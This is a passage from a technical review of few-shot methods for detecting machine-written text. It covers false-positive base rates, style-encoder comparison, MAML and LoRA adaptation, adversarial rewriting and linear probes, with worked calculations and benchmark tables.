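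### How many flagged texts are human

Even at a true FPR of 1%, many flagged texts can be human if machine text is rare. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 submissions, 100 of them machine-written. Its detector has a 1% FPR and catches 58.8% of machine texts, the average for the unadapted classifier that Shen and colleagues tested on unseen MAGE domains. The detector would flag about 59 machine texts and 99 human ones, so about 63% of the flagged texts would be human.

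If a machine wrote 1,000 of the submissions, the same detector would flag 588 machine texts and 90 human ones, so 13% of the flagged texts would be human. On a benchmark that is half machine text, less than 2% of the flagged texts would be human.

The share of flagged submissions that are human-written is far higher if the journal keeps an old threshold of 0.95. At that threshold, the same classifier wrongly flagged 60.4% of human texts from unseen domains. At that rate, with 100 machine texts among the 10,000 submissions, it would flag about 5,980 human texts. Even if it also caught every machine text, 98% of the flagged submissions would be human-written.

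## Few-shot detection by comparing writing style

A developer who has a few texts from a new generator can look for more of its output by comparing writing style, without retraining. An existing encoder turns the known texts and the texts being tested into embeddings, and the detector measures their similarity. Rivera Soto and colleagues proposed this method in 2024 and found that it catches most machine text at a very low false-positive rate if it can judge several texts from the same source together.

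### An encoder trained to recognise authors

Their encoder, UAR (Universal Authorship Representation, called LUAR in later papers), is based on RoBERTa and has 82 million weights. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained it on about 3.6 billion Reddit comments that 5.2 million users posted between January 2015 and October 2019, years before ChatGPT.

The training is contrastive, and treats comments by the same user as similar and comments by different users as unrelated. The two samples from one user come from different times, because people change the subject over months but tend to keep their habits of punctuation, spelling and phrasing. For one sample, a typical contrastive loss is

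−log [exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)],

where s₊ is its cosine similarity to the other sample by the same user, the sum runs over that sample and samples by other users, and τ is a constant.

Suppose τ is 0.1, and a sample has a similarity of 0.8 to another sample by the same author and 0.2 to each of three samples by other users. The loss is 0.007. If one of those users writes more like the author, with a similarity of 0.7, the loss rises to 0.32. Training therefore concentrates on users who are hard to tell apart, which pushes the encoder towards fine differences in style.

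Usernames supply the labels, so the encoder can't pick up formatting cues from texts marked "human" and "machine".

UAR could still rely on topic, since many Reddit users keep returning to the same subjects. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, tested this by hiding words during UAR's training. In the harshest version, they hid all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which make up nearly half of the text. The resulting encoders were usually only slightly worse at finding other texts by the same author, so UAR must be able to work largely from style, though the researchers think some information about topic remains.

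A newer benchmark, *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), supports that view. It compared 40 kinds of embeddings on tasks that depend on style. When topic could help decide whether two passages had the same author, UAR had an AUROC of 0.87 and CISR, another style encoder, had 0.79. When topic was no help, UAR fell to 0.61 and CISR led with 0.66. CISR's developers trained it on harder pairs, matching one author's posts from different forums and contrasting different authors who posted in the same forum.

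### Scoring new texts

To search for a generator's output, the user takes four steps:

1. Collect a support sample from the generator.
2. Run them through the encoder, which combines them into one embedding.
3. Do the same with a set of new texts from one unknown source.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and flag the new set if it is above a threshold.

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their numbers in matching positions, divided by the product of their lengths. In the invented example below, each text's embedding has two numbers, and a set's embedding is the average of its texts' embeddings. UAR instead combines the texts with a trained layer. The embeddings of the two known texts average to (4, 3), which has length 5. The other rows show each embedding and its similarity to that average.

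| Source | First text | Second text | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, known texts | (5, 2) | (3, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Generator, new texts | (5, 3): 0.99 | (1, 5): 0.75 | (3, 4): 0.96 |
| A human writer | (3, 4): 0.96 | (−3, 6): 0.18 | (0, 5): 0.60 |

Taken together, the new machine texts score (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The two sources are easy to separate when each pair is scored together, but no threshold classifies all four texts correctly one at a time, because one of the human texts scores higher than one of the machine texts. Any single text may resemble the generator's style by chance, and averaging reduces that effect.

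### The main test

Rivera Soto and colleagues imitated the arrival of new generators by treating GPT-2 and OPT, an open model from Meta, as the old generators available for training and keeping text from newer ones for testing. Some of the test text was Amazon reviews by Llama-2 and ChatGPT, each prompted to imitate a particular human reviewer. The rest came from M4's arXiv abstracts, peer reviews, WikiHow guides and Wikipedia articles. GPT-4 was too expensive for the reviews, so its text comes only from M4. They left out M4's Reddit answers because the encoder had been trained on Reddit.

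The researchers cut every text to at most 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, and grouped the texts into sets, each from a single source. They used one set from a generator as the support sample, and the detector had to rank that generator's other sets above all the human ones. They repeated this with each of the generator's sets as the support sample.

The table gives the partial AUROC for false-positive rates up to 1%, a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5. The last column converts the result for sets of ten into the average share of machine-written sets detected across that range of false-positive rates.

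| Method | Sets of five | Sets of ten | Average TPR, sets of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAR, trained on Reddit, Twitter and StackExchange | 0.886 | 0.968 | 94% |
| UAR, trained on Reddit | 0.868 | 0.958 | 92% |
| Prototypical network | 0.871 | 0.948 | 90% |
| CISR | 0.839 | 0.933 | 87% |
| Log-rank (untrained) | 0.764 | 0.775 | 55% |
| SBERT, an encoder of meaning | 0.621 | 0.716 | 43% |
| MAML | 0.662 | 0.685 | 37% |
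| OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier | 0.602 | 0.587 | 18% |
| Classifier trained on GPT-2 and OPT | 0.554 | 0.558 | 12% |

A prototypical network averages the embeddings of each class's support texts into one point, the prototype, and assigns a new text to the class with the nearest prototype. Developers train the encoder on many small practice tasks, each with its own support texts, so that it places new texts close to their class's prototype.

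The gap between 0.968 and 0.558 overstates the benefit of a style encoder, because the classifier in the last row was trained only on text from old generators, while UAR had ten examples from the new one. SBERT had the same ten examples and reached only 0.716, so examples alone don't explain UAR's result. But the prototypical network, trained on text from GPT-2 and OPT, came within four percentage points of the best style encoder in average TPR. MAML, which updates its weights on each support sample, did much worse.

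The style encoders had a clearer advantage when the detector had to recognize text from any of several generators. The detector compared each new set with one support sample per generator and used the closest match. With sets of ten, UAR trained on Reddit averaged 0.94 over the five domains. The prototypical network averaged 0.66, and it did no better than chance on peer reviews, WikiHow and Wikipedia.

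The prototypical network also performed better when its human and machine training texts matched in length as well as topic. Its partial AUROC on Amazon reviews was 0.844 when both matched and 0.769 when only topic did. Without matched lengths, the network had evidently learned to use length to distinguish human from machine text.

#### Differences between domains

Results varied a lot by domain, especially with sets of five:

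| Domain | UAR, three sources | CISR | Prototypical network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| arXiv abstracts | 0.890 | 0.996 | 0.951 |
| Peer reviews | 0.914 | 0.819 | 0.885 |
| WikiHow | 0.862 | 0.659 | 0.799 |
| Wikipedia | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.747 |

CISR was nearly perfect on abstracts but poor on WikiHow, so a developer should try more than one encoder on labelled text from the target domain before choosing. The researchers call peer reviews the hardest domain, but in these figures all three methods score lower on Wikipedia.

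The perfect score on Amazon reviews is striking because the prompt told the generators to imitate a human reviewer. But the support sample and the new machine reviews came from the same generator, domain and type of prompt, so the encoder may have matched both the generator's style and the typical output of that prompt. None of these tests measured how well ten essays known to be from one generator would help detect its emails.

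### Trained classifiers on new models, topics and domains

Rivera Soto and colleagues also tested whether a style encoder would make an ordinary supervised classifier more robust. They trained a small classifier on top of a frozen UAR and fine-tuned RoBERTa for comparison. Both models learned from human posts from two Reddit politics forums and text that GPT-2 and OPT generated from such posts. They were then tested on new topics (anime, martial arts, films, personal finance and football) and new domains (Amazon and StackExchange). The table again gives partial AUROC up to a 1% FPR.

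| Test texts | Classifier on UAR | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and OPT, politics | 0.855 | 0.967 |
| Newer generators, politics | 0.540 | 0.536 |
| Newer generators, new topics | 0.526 | 0.514 |
| Newer generators, new domains | 0.541 | 0.501 |

RoBERTa was better on familiar text. UAR was slightly better on unfamiliar text, but both classifiers were close to guessing there. A classifier built on a good style encoder therefore still needs examples from the new generator.

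The newer generators caused almost all of the loss, and changing the topic or domain made little further difference. This seems to contradict the evidence that new domains usually do more harm than new generators, but that evidence comes mostly from classifiers trained on text much closer to the new generators' output. The classifiers here were trained on text from GPT-2 and OPT and tested on text from ChatGPT. The prompts were also different. GPT-2 and OPT continued human posts, while many prompts for the newer models asked for a particular personality, such as a teenager or an activist.

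The paper also reports a TPR of about 40% for both classifiers on the newer generators at a 1% FPR. This is hard to reconcile with the table, since a partial AUROC of 0.54 means an average TPR of only 8% or 9% at FPRs below 1%.

### Why one text is rarely enough

The scores in the main test's table are for sets of texts, and they would be lower for one short essay. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, ran the same test with one text instead of five. UAR's three versions scored 0.87 to 0.89 with five texts, but 0.60 or 0.61 with one. The one-text scores correspond to catching about 20% of machine texts on average at FPRs up to 1%.

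The researchers mention an increase from one text to five only for the support sample. But their five-text results for the older encoders match the 2024 results, in which the new texts also came in sets of five. The improvement therefore probably comes from having more texts on both sides of the comparison.

They also introduced a better encoder, LUSR, which needs no author labels. To train it, they had a language model paraphrase about a million Reddit posts, then trained another model to recover each original post from its paraphrase and two embeddings of the original. One embedding came from an existing encoder of meaning, which they left unchanged. The other came from LUSR, which could improve the recovery only by supplying information missing from the paraphrase and the first embedding, mainly style.

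LUSR scored 0.96 with five known texts and 0.69 with one, the same as Binoculars, which uses none. A user with only one known text therefore gains little from comparing styles on this benchmark. The 2024 and 2026 figures for untrained detectors are not comparable, because log-rank scored 0.764 with sets of five in the earlier paper and 0.50 in the later one.

The same holds for human authors. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) used UAR to recognise bloggers by their style, and AUROC rose from 0.76 with one post to 0.96 with five. Some habits only become apparent in longer samples. For example, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues point out that a single sentence seldom contains enough numbers to show whether its author writes them as words or digits.

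Very short texts can work if there are enough of them. When Rivera Soto and colleagues cut the texts to 32 tokens and used sets of ten, the best version of UAR had a partial AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.968 for texts of up to 128 tokens. To catch 95% of the machine sets, it had to flag 5.4% of the human ones. SBERT improved from 0.716 to 0.809 when the texts were shorter, which is odd for a model that encodes meaning. Perhaps machine texts in these collections begin in similar ways, and cutting them left mostly the openings. If so, similar openings may also explain part of UAR's result on short texts.

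A support sample can also include texts from several generators, for instance when an instructor recognises two machine-written essays but can't tell which model wrote them. With two such texts, CISR scored 0.779 and UAR 0.759.

#### The cost of judging sets

Grouping texts into sets multiplies the number of human texts needed for a 1% FPR. Setting the threshold takes 99 sets instead of 99 texts, and checking it takes 299 sets instead of 299 texts. With ten texts per set and no text in more than one set, that is 990 and 2,990 texts. Reusing texts across sets would reduce these numbers somewhat, but overlapping sets give less information than separate ones.

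Many users also lack multiple documents from the same source. A forum can collect ten posts from a suspicious account, and a university may have several assignments by one student, but a journal often has only a single abstract. Cutting one long essay into pieces would give the encoder more text, but the pieces would share a subject and an occasion, whereas the experiments used separate documents.

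In the published tests, each new set of documents came entirely from one source. If a student wrote five assignments and generated the other five, the set's embedding would mix the two styles, and the results don't show how often the detector would catch this.

### Paraphrased text

Running machine text through an automatic paraphraser changes its style, so it matches the support sample less well. Rivera Soto and colleagues paraphrased a growing share of the machine sets, and both UAR and the prototypical network detected fewer of them. They then paraphrased the support sample as well and scored each new set against whichever version it matched better. This recovered part of the loss in detection.

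LUSR did better at every level of paraphrasing. Its partial AUROC stayed above 0.90 with a paraphrased support sample added, even when most of the machine sets were paraphrases. The same paraphraser produced the support sample and the new texts, so performance might drop more if they came from different paraphrasers.

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) found in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* that few-shot style detectors hold up better than other detectors on disguised machine text, and that more texts per source help.

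### Adapting with 25 examples

Another way to judge single texts is to train the encoder to separate human from machine writing, then adapt the detector with a few examples. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) trained DeBERTa on RAID with the contrastive loss given above, this time using texts of the same class as positive pairs. They averaged the embeddings of each class to get one central point for human texts and one for machine texts. For a new generator, they produced about 25 examples and updated the machine average without changing the encoder or the human average.

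Sandhan and colleagues tested the adaptation on chatbot conversations by two generators absent from the training data. At a Japanese conference in March 2026, they reported that the detection rate rose from 65.0% to 73.0% for GPT-4o and from 67.8% to 78.0% for Claude 3.5. They gave no false-positive rate for this experiment. Moving the machine average can also bring it closer to human texts, so some of the gain may have come from flagging more human and machine texts alike.

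Without adaptation, the detector's performance depended heavily on the domain. On CHEAT, a collection of academic abstracts, it caught 98% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 2% of human ones. An ordinary BERT classifier caught 99% but wrongly flagged 46% of human texts. On M4, the new detector caught only 4% of machine texts. Sandhan and colleagues explain that RAID contains arXiv abstracts, which resemble CHEAT's, while M4's texts are longer and more varied.

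The adaptation was tested only on new generators, so it is unknown whether 25 examples would have fixed the failure on M4. Updating the machine average might help there, since the detector's main error was missing machine text. It is less suited to fixing false positives in a new domain, because the human average would still reflect the old domain.

### Newer generators and newer encoders

Most of M4's generators date from 2023 or earlier, so LUSR's result there is better evidence that encoders have improved than that LUSR can detect text from current models. A supervised detector built on LUSR and trained on MAGE had an AUROC of 0.97 on unseen generators, higher than MAGE's Longformer, and 0.91 on unseen domains, lower than the Longformer. Style may carry over more easily to new generators than to new domains.

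*STEB* raises doubts about whether detection needs a specialised style encoder. On its machine-text detection tasks, the plain pretrained DeBERTa scored 36 out of 100, ahead of every style encoder, including UAR, which scored 25. DeBERTa's pretraining includes spotting words that another model has substituted, which the researchers regard as an early form of machine-text detection. The benchmark's tasks differ from few-shot detection, so these scores don't show which encoder would work best with a support sample.

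A support sample can also go out of date. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained methods to identify whether a text came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama family, using about 30,000 texts from the oldest of four versions of each family. The four best existing methods were about 99.5% accurate on familiar text and about 95% accurate in new domains. Their accuracy fell to between 70% and 72% on later versions from the same families, and to between 63% and 65% when the domain changed as well. The paper's own method, which compares how probable the text is under a separate model of each family, was 84% accurate on later versions and 74% accurate when both changed.

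These methods used far more than a handful of examples, and their task was only to distinguish generators from one another, not to recognise human writing. The drop in performance between versions still suggests that a developer should collect a new support sample after each major release.

Recent generators have recognisable styles. Desai and colleagues asked language models to identify which model had written a single story, news article or opinion piece, without giving them any examples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but only 35% of texts from eight other companies. It named the exact version of a 2026 model correctly for only one of 1,792 texts.

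The three strongest models attributed at least 89% of texts by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues note that this fits Anthropic's reports that the two models' developers had trained on Claude's output. A support sample of Claude's text might therefore also match Kimi K3's. That would help a user who only wants to detect machine text, but mislead one who wants to know which model wrote it.

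## Few-shot adaptation by updating the classifier

A developer with labelled texts from a new source can train the detector further on them, which changes its weights as well as its threshold. The updated detector can judge single texts, which style comparison rarely does well. But a small sample contains many accidental patterns, and the detector may learn these instead of signs of authorship.

### Plain fine-tuning

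Shen and colleagues fine-tuned their ordinary RoBERTa classifier on additional texts from FAID's unseen domain, IELTS exam essays. Its accuracy at classifying other essays as human, machine or mixed rose from 72.7% to 91.5%, close to its 93.7% on familiar academic text. When the generators were also unseen, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.7% to 88.2%. FAID's own detector, which adds the embeddings of new texts to a database instead of retraining, reached only 62.8% and 66.6% in these two settings.

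Shen and colleagues used the validation sets released with the benchmark and do not give their size, so it is unclear how many texts this took. *FAID* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, built the domain from 150 human essays and counterparts that models from four families wrote or edited. The validation set therefore probably contains fewer than 150 human essays, but it could contain many more machine and mixed texts. If versions of the same essay appear in both the validation and test sets, the test was easier than judging essays on new subjects. The result shows that plain fine-tuning can recover most of the performance lost in a new domain, but not that ten essays of each kind would be enough.

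Liu and colleagues also added labelled texts from a new source to the training data. With Llama 3.1 as the new source, this improved supervised detectors by 13.2% on average at telling human from machine text. Untrained detectors also improved when labelled texts from the new source helped set their thresholds, so some of the benefit may come from a better threshold alone.

For the harder task of identifying which model wrote a text, Liu and colleagues added 100 to 800 labeled texts from a new domain. Performance rose by only 3.7% on average, and they conclude that effective adaptation to new domains "remains elusive even with additional labeled data". But the detectors sometimes lost little performance when the domain changed, which left little for extra labels to improve. On social-science writing, a RoBERTa trained on science and engineering texts had an F1 of 0.814, compared with 0.818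 for one trained on social science.

### Overfitting and unlucky samples

A classifier overfits when it learns details of its training texts that do not hold for other texts, which happens easily with a small support sample. The smaller RoBERTa turns each text into 768 numbers, and a linear layer can almost always separate 20 such embeddings perfectly, even with random labels, because it has far more weights than there are texts. A perfect score on a support sample of ten human and ten machine essays is therefore no evidence that the detector has learned anything about authorship, since it may have learned only that most of the human essays were about school.

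The result also depends on which texts are sampled. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 32 to 256 labelled texts from each of four datasets, and repeated each experiment with three random samples. On OUTFOX, a collection of student essays, average accuracy was 90.8% with 64 labels but 87.7% with 128. The standard deviation across the three runs with 128 labels was 9.6 points, so the drop probably reflects an unlucky sample or training run. A developer with only one set of labelled texts would not see this variation.

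Training less of the model can make results more stable. When Liu and colleagues extended a detector to a new source model from a few examples, averaging each source's embeddings gave steadier results than training a small neural network to compare them. F1 still fell from about 0.67 with one new model to below 0.6 when two were added at once.

Shen and colleagues try to limit overfitting by updating only a small part of the classifier and by first training it to adapt well from a few examples.

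### LoRA, or updating fewer weights

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small correction to some of them. For a matrix of weights W, the model instead uses

W + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices, r is their width and α sets the size of the correction. In the larger RoBERTa, W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or about a million numbers. With r = 16, B has 1,024 × 16 numbers and A has 16 × 1,024, for a total of 32,768. Training therefore adjusts about 3% as many numbers as W contains.

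Shen and colleagues add these corrections in every layer, to two of the matrices that control how each token takes in information from the others. With the classification layer, about 2.6 million weights are trainable, or 0.7% of the model. That is still far more than 20 texts can determine, so the result depends heavily on the weights' starting values.

### MAML, or learning where to start

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) chooses those starting values by practising adaptation on domains that already have labels. Shen and colleagues treat each source domain as a separate task:

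1. Pick several source domains. From each, draw ten human and ten machine texts as a practice support sample, and 16 more of each as a practice test.
2. For each domain, start from the shared weights θ and take three small training steps on its support sample. This gives adapted weights θ′.
3. Measure the loss of θ′ on that domain's practice test.
4. Average the resulting gradients over the domains, and move θ in the direction that should lower the loss after adaptation.
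5. Repeat 2,000 times.

For a new domain, the developer starts from the final θ and takes three training steps on ten human and ten machine texts from that domain. MAML optimizes θ to work after a few steps of adaptation, whereas ordinary training optimizes the weights to work on the source domains without any.

One of the three steps is

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ),

where L is the loss on the support sample, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. To improve θ exactly, full MAML has to calculate how a change in θ would change θ′, which requires second derivatives. First-order MAML skips this calculation and applies the practice test's gradient at θ′ directly to θ.

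Suppose the model has one weight, θ, and the loss is (θ − 1)²/2 on both the support sample and the practice test. Starting from θ = 0, one step with η = 0.5 gives θ′ = 0.5. First-order MAML updates θ using the gradient at θ′, which is −0.5. But changing θ changes θ′ by only half as much, so the exact gradient is −0.25. The first-order gradient therefore has the correct sign but is twice as large as it should be. Shen and colleagues use η = 0.001, at which the two gradients in this example would differ by only 0.1%.

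### Results with ten labels per class

Shen and colleagues repeated their test on MAGE, leaving each of ten domains out of training in turn. The table shows the percentage of machine texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate. "Original" is the fully fine-tuned classifier, and "adapted" is the MAML and LoRA version after training on ten human and ten machine texts from the new domain, averaged over five random support samples. "Combined" mixes both detectors' scores.

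| Held-out domain | Original | Adapted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit debates | 86.6 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| Reddit explanations (ELI5) | 66.2 | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 60.2 | 58.4 | 66.0 |
| Very short stories | 37.4 | 44.6 | 53.2 |
| Scientific texts | 72.0 | 69.4 | 76.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 69.2 | 72.0 | 78.8 |
| News (TLDR) | 62.6 | 71.8 | 75.0 |
| Stories written from prompts | 55.2 | 73.8 | 83.2 |
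| News (XSum) | 27.4 | 44.8 | 42.0 |
| Yelp reviews | 50.8 | 54.8 | 62.4 |
| Average | 58.8 | 62.5 | 69.0 |

Adaptation alone raised the average by less than four points. It helped most on stories written from prompts and on XSum news articles, where the original detector missed many machine-written texts. But it lowered the detection rate on ELI5 by 18 points and did slightly worse on two other domains. In Shen and colleagues' results, the combined detector did better than the original on nine domains and slightly worse on ELI5, although they write that it improved on all ten.

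Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Each domain has at most 500 human test texts, so the five or six highest-scoring ones determine the threshold. The researchers also trained each detector only once. The drop on ELI5 is too large to attribute to chance, so a developer should compare an adapted detector with the old one before replacing it.

Shen and colleagues also trained a detector on MAGE and adapted it to each of five HC3 domains. The original detector caught 89.6% of machine texts on average. Adaptation lowered this to 86.0%, mainly because the rate on open-domain questions fell from 88.8% to 64.2%. The combined detector caught 92.1%. On HC3's set of ELI5 answers, adaptation raised the rate from 92.4% to 96.6%. The source domains included ELI5 in this test, unlike in the MAGE test.

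### Whether the labels do the work

Shen and colleagues varied the number of labelled texts per class on HC3. The adapted detector caught 87.3% of machine texts with five per class, 86.4% with ten, 87.7% with 20 and 87.3% with 50. They conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the learned starting point, not the particular examples.

These results are all below the original detector's 89.6%, so this test is poorly suited to showing the benefit. More labels might help more on MAGE's held-out domains, where the original detector's performance dropped much more, but the researchers varied the number of labels only on HC3.

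The flat results may also come from how little the detector trains on the labels. Three steps with η = 0.001 may barely change the weights, in which case five texts and 50 texts would give nearly the same detector. Testing the learned starting point before it trains on any labels would help check this, but Shen and colleagues do not report that test. They also do not compare MAML with plain fine-tuning on the same 20 texts. In their FAID experiment, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy by 19 points, which suggests that labels can matter a great deal when a detector trains on them properly.

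If MAML helps mainly through the starting point it learns, it should fail when the practice tasks do not resemble the real one. This may explain its poor result in the style study by Rivera Soto and colleagues, where the practice text came from GPT-2 and OPT and the test text came from much newer models. Shen and colleagues used nine varied domains for practice and tested on a held-out domain with text from the same pool of generators, including HC3's ChatGPT. Their results are therefore evidence about new domains, while the style study suggests that MAML may adapt poorly to new generators.

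### Combining the original and adapted detectors

The combined detector gives each text the score

p = wo + (1 − w)a, with w = 2|o − 0.5|,

where o is the original detector's score and a is the adapted detector's. If the original score is 0.5, only the adapted detector counts. As the original score approaches 0 or 1, the adapted detector counts for less and less.

It may seem odd to trust the original detector most when it is most confident, because its worst errors are confident ones. But even a small contribution from the adapted detector can change the order of texts with nearly equal scores. Suppose a human text and a machine text both score 0.98 on the original detector, and 0.2 and 0.9 on the adapted one. The weight w is 0.96 for both, and the combined scores are

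- human text: 0.96 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.949
- machine text: 0.96 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.977

The original detector could not tell these texts apart, but a threshold of 0.96 now separates them. For original scores above 0.5, the formula is equivalent to

1 − p = (1 − o)(1 + 2(o − a)).

When the original detector scored a text close to 1, the score's distance from 1 therefore grows up to about threefold if the adapted detector disagrees, and hardly changes if it agrees. In the example, both texts start at a distance of 0.02, which grows to 0.051 for the human text and 0.023 for the machine text. These small differences matter at a 1% false-positive rate because the threshold then lies among the highest-scoring human texts.

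With a threshold of 0.5, the combination would still classify the human text in the example as machine-written, because its combined score is 0.949. Even if the adapted detector gives a text a score of 0, the combined score falls below 0.5 only if the original score was below about 0.81. The original detector gave 60.4% of human texts from unseen MAGE domains a score of 0.95 or more. Their combined scores would all be at least 0.855, so correcting these errors still requires a new threshold.

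Shen and colleagues chose this formula after comparing it with other ways of mixing the scores. The best fixed-weight mixture caught 63.6% of machine texts on MAGE. A mixture that gave the adapted detector more weight when it was confident caught only 49.7%. They made these comparisons on the same ten domains they used to measure the chosen formula's 69.0%, so that figure is probably a little too high. The gain on HC3 gives the formula some further support.

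They also estimated how much information the original and adapted scores contain by fitting a likelihood-ratio rule with labels from the target domain. The rule caught 76.1% of machine texts when it used both scores, compared with 57.7% for the original score alone and 59.7% for the adapted score alone, so the adapted detector evidently adds information that the original lacks. But the rule divides the scores into a grid of 196 cells, and fitting it takes far more labels than a support sample provides. The combined detector also has to run two classifiers on every text.

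### Adversarial training with few labels

Another way to get more from a small sample is to generate harder training texts from it. Duan and colleagues do this with a method called REACT. The detector first trains normally on the labelled texts for three passes. For three more passes, it goes through these steps with each text:

1. A small Llama model rewrites the text to sound more human. As guides, it receives the most human-like and most machine-like texts in a pool, according to a second detector that learns to imitate the main one.
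2. The main detector trains on the original text with its own label, and on the rewrite with the label "machine" and half the weight.
3. A contrastive loss pulls the embeddings of a machine text and its rewrite together, and pushes the embeddings of a human text and its rewrite apart.
4. The rewrite joins the pool.

The detector learns to flag human texts that a model has rewritten, so it may not suit an institution that allows people to polish their writing with AI.

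Averaged over the four datasets, REACT's accuracy rose from 90.9% with 32 labels to 96.4% with 256. Plain RoBERTa rose from 82.3% to 94.9%, so REACT's advantage shrank from 8.6 points to 1.4. Training REACT requires generating a rewrite of each text in every adversarial pass, which is harder to justify when a few hundred labels are available.

RAID was the hardest of the four datasets. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three samples, in per cent.

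| Labels in total | RoBERTa, accuracy | REACT, accuracy | RoBERTa, TPR at 1% FPR | REACT, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 72.1 ± 4.6 | 79.3 ± 0.9 | 25.3 ± 22.3 | 33.1 ± 27.0 |
| 64 | 69.1 ± 6.6 | 84.6 ± 3.8 | 19.8 ± 18.3 | 64.3 ± 13.7 |
| 128 | 86.6 ± 1.9 | 87.4 ± 0.9 | 67.8 ± 9.4 | 71.8 ± 2.3 |
| 256 | 90.6 ± 2.0 | 92.4 ± 1.5 | 79.6 ± 7.0 | 83.3 ± 3.6 |

Duan and colleagues emphasise that REACT's accuracy varies little between samples. Its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate varies much more. With 32 labels, the standard deviation of that rate was 27 points on RAID and 28 on OUTFOX, where the mean was 73.6%. A developer with so few labels could get a useful detector or a nearly useless one, and could hardly tell which from the accuracy.

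An untrained detector can still be the better choice when there are very few labels. On RAID, Fast-DetectGPT caught 70.0% of machine texts at the same false-positive rate, more than either classifier with 32 or 64 labels. But untrained detectors have done much worse on text from generators newer than those in RAID.

The training and test texts in these experiments came from the same dataset, so the results show how many labels it takes to build a detector for one source from a general-purpose encoder, not how well an existing detector adapts to another source. Even so, plain RoBERTa's 72% to 88% accuracy with 32 labels is far better than the roughly 50% that Zellers and colleagues got with up to 256 of Grover's news articles. A small sample can be enough to train a moderately accurate detector if the encoder is good and the texts are not too hard to tell apart.

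In one test on a new source, Duan and colleagues also trained detectors on OUTFOX's essays and tested them on HC3 without using any HC3 labels. REACT's accuracy was 87.0% with 32 essays and 87.1% with 256, so more OUTFOX labels did not help on HC3. Plain RoBERTa averaged 52.4%. Its low average F1 of 0.18 indicates that it labelled most texts human, which a lower threshold might partly correct. The comparison with RADAR looks unreliable, because RADAR's reported accuracy was exactly 35.4% for every number of labels, with no variation between samples. REACT's result suggests that training on rewrites makes a detector less dependent on its original domain. Nobody has yet tested whether adding a few labelled HC3 texts would improve REACT further.

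## Few-shot classifiers on frozen features

A developer with few labels can also leave the pretrained model unchanged, use its embeddings of the labelled texts as frozen features, and train only a small classifier on them. Fine-tuning the smaller RoBERTa adjusts 125 million weights, so the embeddings can shift to fit chance patterns in the support sample. A linear classifier on RoBERTa's frozen embeddings has only 769 weights, one for each of the 768 numbers in an embedding plus a constant.

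Even 769 weights can separate 20 texts perfectly, so developers restrict the classifier further. They can reduce each embedding to fewer numbers, or add a penalty for large weights to the cross-entropy, usually λ times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose two numbers in the embedding are both 1 for machine texts and −1 for human ones. Weights of 4 and 0 give the same scores as weights of 2 and 2, but their squares add up to 16 instead of 8. The penalty therefore favours spreading the decision over several features, so that it doesn't depend on a single accidental difference. It does not protect against a misleading cue that holds throughout the sample, such as a consistent difference in length between human and machine texts.

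### Linear probes on a large language model

Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, used the frozen features of Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Their linear probe works in four steps:

1. Run each text through Llama and keep the last token's list of 4,096 numbers from each of the 32 layers. Llama reads from left to right, so only the last token's numbers depend on the whole text.
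2. Reduce each list to 100 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the texts vary most and keeps each text's position along them. PCA uses no labels.
3. Train a separate logistic regression for each layer, with a penalty on large weights, and scale its weights to length 1.
4. Score a new text by its weighted sum in each layer, averaged over all the layers.

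A second version joins the layers into one list of 3,200 numbers and trains a single classifier on it. It did almost as well on familiar text but transferred less well, so the figures below are for the layer-averaged version.

When neural networks replaced the linear classifier, AUROC fell as the networks became more complex, on both familiar and new domains. This suggests that a linear boundary in Llama's features separates human from machine text well, and that extra flexibility mostly causes overfitting.

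### Transfer compared with fine-tuning

Quaremba and colleagues compared the probe with 16 other detectors on four benchmarks. They took four sets of texts from each benchmark. The sets differ in domain for DetectRL, in language for MultiSocial, in generator for RAID, and for TSM in the task the model performed on a Wikipedia article, such as summarising or extending a paragraph. Each set had 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts.

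When the training and test texts came from the same set, the probe matched or beat all 16 detectors every time. The transfer test used one set for training and another from the same benchmark for testing. On DetectRL's arXiv texts, for example, probes trained on Reddit, Yelp or news texts had an average AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.911 for fine-tuned RoBERTa. The next table shows results averaged over the four sets in each benchmark.

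| Benchmark | Probe, same set | RoBERTa, same set | Probe, transfer | RoBERTa, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL (domains) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.853 |
| MultiSocial (languages) | 0.939 | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.764 |
| RAID (generators) | 0.988 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.947 |
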